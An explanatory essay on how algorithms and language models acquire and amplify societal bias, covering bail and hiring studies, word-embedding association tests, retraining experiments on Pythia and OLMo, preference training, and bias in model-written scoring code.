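### Judges and algorithms in bail decisions

American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by predicting whether the defendants will commit a crime or fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model on defendants' behaviour and compared its decisions with those of judges. They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and its results suggested that judges often treated irrelevant information as informative. Cowgill cites the study as showing that an algorithm can reduce demographic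 bias, a result that fits the theory that models gain most from inconsistent decision-makers.

A model can improve on judges and still discriminate. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) asked whether a model would treat white and Black defendants in New York City alike if they were equally likely to misbehave after release. This is again hard to measure because nobody sees how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

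Arnold and colleagues estimated the average risk of all defendants by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others. Suppose that 12% of released defendants misbehave when a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 15% misbehave when a judge releases 90%. Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated average risk of 18%. Repeating the calculation for each race makes it possible to compare defendants of different races at equal risk.

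The model recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This accounted for 77% of the total racial gap of about 10 points in its recommendations. A simpler model, based on a widely used risk assessment, discriminated to a similar degree. The training data for both models excluded race.

The judges discriminated too. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributed about two thirds of the racial gap in their release rates to discrimination. The 77% figure is a share of a different gap, so comparing the two does not show that the model discriminated more than the judges.

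A model can discriminate without using race as an input if its other inputs differ between white and Black defendants who pose the same risk. For example, if police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a count of past arrests will overstate their risk. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) measured such differences and removed them from the inputs. The resulting models no longer discriminated by this measure, and were also more accurate because they corrected for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants.

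### People who use a model's advice

In practice, people often make the final decision with a model's help, and they can add errors or correct the model's. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. For most of these judges, the decisions to overrule it were no better than random.

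Recruiters may defer to a model instead. In Cowgill's experiment, screeners who judged independently agreed with 60% of the model's choices, excluding applicants who withdrew. When screeners knew the model's choices, they agreed with 85%. This deference is useful if the model is better than the screeners, but it also means that they may not correct a biased one. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI models that favoured certain races, and concluded that biased recommendations limit people's agency.

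Advice from a less biased model can reduce bias in human decisions. In recruitment field experiments, Avery and coauthors found that showing evaluators an AI system's scores closed a gender gap in their assessments that had disadvantaged women. They calculated that the system would have to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than human evaluation alone. Another recent field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in finding work much better than recruiters did. Finding work depends on the wider labour market rather than one company's interviewers, although other employers may be prejudiced too.

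### Conditions for copying, reducing or reversing bias

| Effect on the original bias | Conditions that favour it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it | The label is the decision itself, or counts unselected people as failures, and people decided consistently | Theory and the stop-and-frisk simulation |
| Reduces it | The label reflects real outcomes, and inconsistent decisions gave enough disadvantaged people a chance to succeed | Cowgill's hiring experiment |
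| Reverses it | Outcomes are correct but known only for selected people, whom prejudiced decision-makers chose partly on unrecorded evidence | Theory and the stop-and-frisk simulation |

Reversal has the weakest support in practice. None of these field studies observed it, and the hiring data that came closest to meeting its conditions showed no sign that recruiters used informative evidence missing from the records. The evidence for reduction is stronger, but the effect depends on the group and the model's design, as the opposite results for women and for Black and Hispanic applicants show. A developer who knows only that the original decision-makers were prejudiced therefore cannot predict the direction of a model's bias.

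## Language models and the associations in their training text

A language model can learn societal bias without anyone labelling an example, because the text it learns from supplies the labels. Its main training task is to predict the next word of a passage, and the correct answer is whatever word the writer used. If writers mostly call nurses "she", a model that predicts their words well will do the same. Developers later train the model on example answers and ratings, which depend on human judgement as other labels do. Experiments that change the text and retrain the model show that the text is a source of bias. There is less evidence about the later stages, and it is mixed.

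### The next word as the label

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argue that much of a language model's behaviour follows from its training task, which is to predict the next word of Internet text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks where the likelihood of a sentence should not matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. They list societal bias as another effect of this training, based on earlier research rather than their own experiments.

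A language model's label is the next word in the text, and as with any other label, the model learns the average. If 100 passages in the training text begin "The nurse said that", and the next word is "she" in 90 of them and "he" in 10, the model learns to give "she" a probability of 90%, whatever the reason for that share.

The share of nurses described as women in the training text can differ from the share of nurses who are women, because writers leave out what they take for granted. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse". Prejudice, writing habits and real differences between occupations all affect these word counts, and next-word prediction does not separate them.

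How software picks words can then exaggerate an imbalance. Many programs use a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 in favor of "she" become 81 to 1, so the model writes "she" almost 99% of the time. Image models that always choose the likelier gender exaggerate imbalances similarly.

### Stereotypes in word embeddings

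Researchers first studied these associations closely in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. One widely used method, GloVe, starts by counting how often each word appears near every other word. If Xᵢⱼ is the count for words i and j, GloVe chooses vectors wᵢ and uⱼ and constants bᵢ and cⱼ so that

wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

The label here is literally a count from the text. Words that appear in similar company end up with similar vectors.

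Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an embedding that another method, word2vec, had produced from Google News articles. They searched for pairs of words, x and y, whose difference x − y pointed in nearly the same direction as "she" − "he". The search favours contrasts because it cannot return an analogy such as "she is to doctor as he is to doctor", where the paired words have no difference to compare. Ten American crowdworkers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of the workers considered 29 pairs stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king". Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell later tried to remove analogies like these with an adversary.

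In a second test, which did not use analogies, the team measured how much closer each occupation's vector was to "she" than to "he". These measurements had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were. They also agreed closely with measurements from a GloVe embedding trained on web pages (correlation 0.81), so the pattern was not limited to Google News.

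Gender also affected the embeddings of words that do not refer to it. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. A model could therefore recover the association even after its developer deleted every explicitly gendered word, and classifiers of biographies did so.

### The association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test, to embeddings. In the original test, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can, and they sort faster when the pairing fits an association they hold. The adapted test replaces speed with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right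 angles.

Let A and B be two sets of attribute words, such as male and female terms. The association of a word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

For two sets of target words, X and Y, such as science and arts terms, the effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

Suppose two science words have associations of 0.05 and 0.03, and two arts words have −0.02 and −0.06. The averages differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation is about 0.05, so d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is about 1.6. If all four associations were a tenth as large, d would be the same. A large d can therefore come from small differences, because d measures how far apart the two sets are relative to the spread of the associations.

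The researchers used a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text (a token is roughly a word). They found large effect sizes for both harmless associations and prejudices.

| Association | Effect size in the embedding | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.41 | 1.17 |
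| Men's names with career, women's names with family | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with arts | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because one describes variation between words and the other describes variation between people. The embedding also does not represent the opinions of any particular population.

The same method also recovered facts about occupations and names. Across 50 occupations, association with female terms correlated at 0.90 with women's share of the workforce in 2015 US statistics. For first names used by both sexes, association with female terms correlated at 0.84 with the proportion of people with each name who are women. The published version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, describes text as containing "recoverable and accurate imprints" of historic biases.

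Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also used names from a hiring experiment in which résumés with European American names led to 50% more interview offers than identical résumés with African American names. In the embedding, the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.28 or 1.50 depending on the list of pleasant words. No program in this test chose between applicants, so the result does not establish that one would favor the same names for interviews.

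The test also systematically overestimates bias, according to a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024). A correlation with workforce statistics cannot show which training passages produced the embedding's associations.

### Removing documents and retraining

Researchers can test which documents contribute to an association by deleting some of them and training again. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, with 20 years of *New York Times* articles and with Simple English Wikipedia. Retraining once for every document would take too long, so they approximated how far each relevant word's vector would move without a given document. They used these estimates to pick the documents that seemed to contribute most to an association, then removed those documents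 and retrained to check.

The predictions were very accurate, with a squared correlation of at least 0.985 between predicted and actual changes in every setting. Removing documents chosen by the method significantly changed the measured association in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for randomly chosen documents.

In the newspaper text, the embedding associated men with science and women with arts, with an effect size of 1.14. Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed this association. The same articles also affected word2vec, a different kind of embedding. Removing the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1% of the total, reduced its effect size from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary analogies.

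A reader could see why most of the influential articles had the effect they did. Many of those that strengthened the stereotype, including obituaries and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, described the work of male scientists and engineers. Those that weakened it included interviews with female doctors and scientists, and a report on unequal pay and recognition in astronomy. An article that strengthens the stereotype can be accurate. The bias arises from how many such articles there are, or from whose work the newspaper chose to cover.

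Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related ones, so counting how often words appear together misses part of the association's source. Removing the ten Wikipedia documents that a count-based method ranked highest reduced the association by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten that Brunet and colleagues' method selected.

These results identify a source of the measured bias, but the bias is probably less concentrated than they suggest. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. A rare word's vector depends on few passages, so deleting a handful can change it substantially and shift the overall test score. Removing 0.07% of the articles may have changed the vectors of a few rare words much more than the newspaper's overall portrayal of women.

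### Rewriting the text of a language model

Similar experiments on full language models are expensive, but a few exist. *Pythia* (2023) presents a family of open models that lets researchers resume training with the same text in the same order. The Pythia team repeated the last 7% of training with gendered pronouns swapped, and for one model the last 21%. Measured gender bias fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from a bias toward stereotypes to a bias toward their opposites.

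Because everything else stayed the same, this is strong evidence that pronouns in the training text cause some of the bias. The last text a model learns from may have extra influence, so the result does not mean that 7% of the text caused all of the bias.

*Rewriting History* (2025) confirms the result on a newer family of models. The intervention swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. The models had been more accurate on sentences that fitted the stereotype than on sentences that contradicted it. The swap narrowed this gap at both model sizes, for professions associated with men and for those associated with women.

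In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models, from training runs that included ten random starting points and 25 mixtures of training text. Biases emerged very early in pretraining, the long first stage of next-word prediction, and overall changed little afterwards. This is compatible with the pronoun experiments if bias stays stable only while the training text keeps repeating the same associations.

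Experiments that need less compute may soon make such tests more common. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that small models trained on limited text acquire biases in much the same way as BERT, a standard older model. The match is less certain for some groups, because BERT's training text mentions Black and Muslim people much more than the small models' text does.

### From word counts to a model's sentences

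Researchers who cannot retrain a model can compare its output with counts from its training text, if the developer has published that text. *The Pile* (2021) gives such counts for one open collection. Words like "military" and "criminal" appeared disproportionately with "he", and "married" and "happy" with "she". Overall, the words around "he" and "she" were about equally positive, so a check of sentiment alone would have missed the difference.

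Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared how OLMo 7B and its public training text, Dolma, associate gender with occupations. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then gave three versions of the model neutral, positive and negative openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and classified the gender in more than three million responses.

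The table shows how far the gender split was from 50:50. A value of 25 points means a split of 75:25, in either direction. The second version had further training on example answers, and the third also learned from preferences between answers.

| Occupations | Training text | Base model | With example answers | With preferences too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 37 points | 43 points | 28 points | 23 points |
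| Computing and mathematics | 32 points | 37 points | 1 point | 18 points |
| Healthcare support | 1 point | 2 points | 25 points | 37 points |
| Average of all occupations | 25 points | 35 points | 21 points | 25 points |

The base model, which was trained only to predict text, exaggerated the imbalance in its training text. The third version over-represented women in most occupations, although it still associated men more with manual work than with other work. Its average imbalance of 25 points equals that of the training text, but much of it is in the opposite direction, toward women.

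A base model can learn about occupations only from its text, so the text must be the source of the association, but the counts may not identify which parts of the text produced it. Two words in one sentence may refer to different people, and Brunet and colleagues showed that indirect associations also matter. Part of the exaggeration could also come from the measurement, because Thaler and colleagues discarded responses that contained either no gendered words or words for both genders.

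### How ratings become a reward

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers written by a person or another model. The label is still the next word. In a further stage, a rater chooses between two answers to the same request, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ again converts a number into a probability.

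The reward model therefore learns the raters' average preference, including any prejudice in it. Suppose raters compare two equally good answers, one in standard English and one in African American English, and choose the standard one 60% of the time. The difference in reward is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers next adjust the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its earlier behaviour. The best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β). If the model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 1, it will now give the standard one 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 58 and the share rises to 98%. Preference training can therefore turn a slight bias among raters into almost uniform behaviour. The same calculation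 applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative that optimises the same balance without a separate reward model.

This example is invented, but a similar bias among raters of answers is plausible, because annotators labelling offensive language did judge tweets in African American English more harshly. Real preferences can also work against a stereotype. Thaler and colleagues examined the comparisons used to train the third version of OLMo. These comparisons came from another model rather than from human raters. Men outnumbered women in both sets of answers, but the average imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). This difference may have pushed the model towards writing about women, but the researchers could not confirm that because they did not retrain the model on different comparisons.

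### The shift towards women in OLMo 3

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed a newer model, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, through four stages of training. At each stage, they asked the model for stories about workers in 15 occupations. For half of the 19,200 stories, the request specified the worker's gender, and for the rest the model had to choose one.

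When the model chose a character's gender, later versions wrote about women more often. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after DPO, and 3.14 times after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Except in the most male-dominated occupations, the models wrote about women more often than women's share of the jobs would suggest, so workforce statistics do not explain the increase.

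The training examples do not explain the shift either. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the example answers, and most mentions of the chosen occupations were associated with men. Word counts alone would suggest a much smaller shift, or one in the opposite direction. The study shows when the shift appeared but does not identify its cause.

Even the timing is uncertain. A base model cannot follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person description to continue, but asked the later versions directly for a story. Some of the first and largest jump may come from this change of prompt. Thaler and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. The three later versions of OLMo 3 received the same prompts, but the differences between them were small and the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

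When the request stated the gender, later training affected stories about men and women differently, in less obvious ways. It made the content of stories about men more varied at every stage. For women, the increase was smaller after training on example answers and not significant after the other two stages. Later versions also described people less favourably in general, but the decline was smaller for women. Both effects were modest compared with that of occupation. Mechanics and teachers differed by 2.15 standard deviations in how favourably the stories portrayed them, while men and women differed by 0.20 in the base model.

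### Tests with résumés and dialect

Researchers can test how a model treats applicants by giving it the same résumé with different names, much as William Evans entered one applicant twice at St George's. This test detects an effect of the name, but it cannot show whether the effect came from pretraining, example answers or ratings.

Studies have found different biases. Gadhia and colleagues' review of earlier work says that JobFair, a 2024 benchmark, found that commercial models consistently favoured women when ranking résumés, across several industries. A 2023 study by Kotek, Dockum and Sun gave models ambiguous sentences about people in different jobs and asked whom a pronoun referred to. The models' answers followed gender stereotypes more closely than the actual workforce does. A 2025 comparison with Swiss labour statistics found that both open and proprietary models tended to invent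 female workers, much as OLMo 3 did.

Tests that never name a group can reveal other associations. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models made what they called covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. A developer can train a model to avoid hostile statements about Black people without changing how it responds to African American English. Gadhia and colleagues cite this as one of several studies suggesting that later training changes how a model expresses bias but leaves the underlying associations in place.

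### Bias in programs that models write

A language model can also write a bias into a program, which then applies it to everyone. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, asked nine open models to complete functions that score job applicants, college applicants or patients. The prompts did not mention fairness, but they included a fair example and a list of inputs with both relevant qualities, such as skills or symptoms, and sensitive ones, such as race. The researchers counted a program as biased if its rules gave different groups different numbers of points.

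On average, 64% of the programs were biased when the models wrote them directly, and 40% when the models first wrote out their reasoning. Programs for medical treatment were biased most often, at 81% and 54%. But the improvement came mostly from models whose code got worse. In four models, reasoning lowered a standard code-quality score by 24% to 70%, and the average share of biased programs fell from about 68% to 21%. In the other five, quality fell by at most 6% or improved, and the share fell only from 61% to 56%. An incomplete or broken program may contain fewer rules of any kind, and the test would count it as unbiased.

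A model could reason cautiously and still write an unfair program. One model wrote that it should avoid disadvantaging certain groups, then produced code that gave an extra point to men and to minority applicants. The measure counts favoring either group as bias, so the percentages do not show which groups benefited.

The study found bias but did not identify its source. The models may have learned such rules from code, ordinary text or later training. The request could also have encouraged these rules, because a programmer given race as an input might assume that the function should use it. All nine models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and ranged from Llama 2 to Qwen3, so the percentages may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

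### Why audits disagree

Two audits can reach opposite conclusions because they summarise the same behaviour differently. Suppose a model writes about women in 50% of its stories about artists, 10% of those about engineers and 1% of those about carpenters. If later training multiplies all the odds by 3.14, the shares become 76%, 26% and 3%. The average would show a shift in favour of women, but the ranking of occupations would still match the stereotype. This is roughly what happened in OLMo 3, where male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters. The choice of summary may also explain why Yahia and colleagues found overall bias stable in later training while Gadhia and colleagues found a large shift.

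Results also depend on the prompt. Thaler and colleagues found that the base version of the first OLMo under-represented women compared with the workforce, while the base version of OLMo 3 over-represented them in nearly all of 84 occupations. Both the training text and the test differed between the two models. One test used third-person openings and looked for gendered words, and the other used first-person descriptions and had a second model judge the character's gender. Nobody can say how much of the reversal comes from the models themselves without running both tests on both models.

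Some differences between models are also small compared with the effect of wording. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), the average stereotype scores of ten models ranged from 0.521 to 0.552 in English. Adding a sentence stating that common stereotypes are true raised these scores by an average of 0.013, about two fifths of the range between models, while a neutral sentence changed them by less than 0.003. In the other languages tested, the models' average scores ranged only from 0.510 to 0.521, so a ranking based on English alone could suggest differences that nearly vanish in another language.

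The bias a test finds in a model also depends on how realistic the prompt is and which task it sets. Later training may have covered one task, such as ranking résumés, but not others, such as resolving pronouns or inventing characters. A model that has learned to treat named applicants carefully can still write a scoring rule that uses race. Yahia and colleagues found that later training largely preserved the internal patterns that contribute to bias, even where it slightly changed a model's stated preferences. An unbiased result on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer holds the association.
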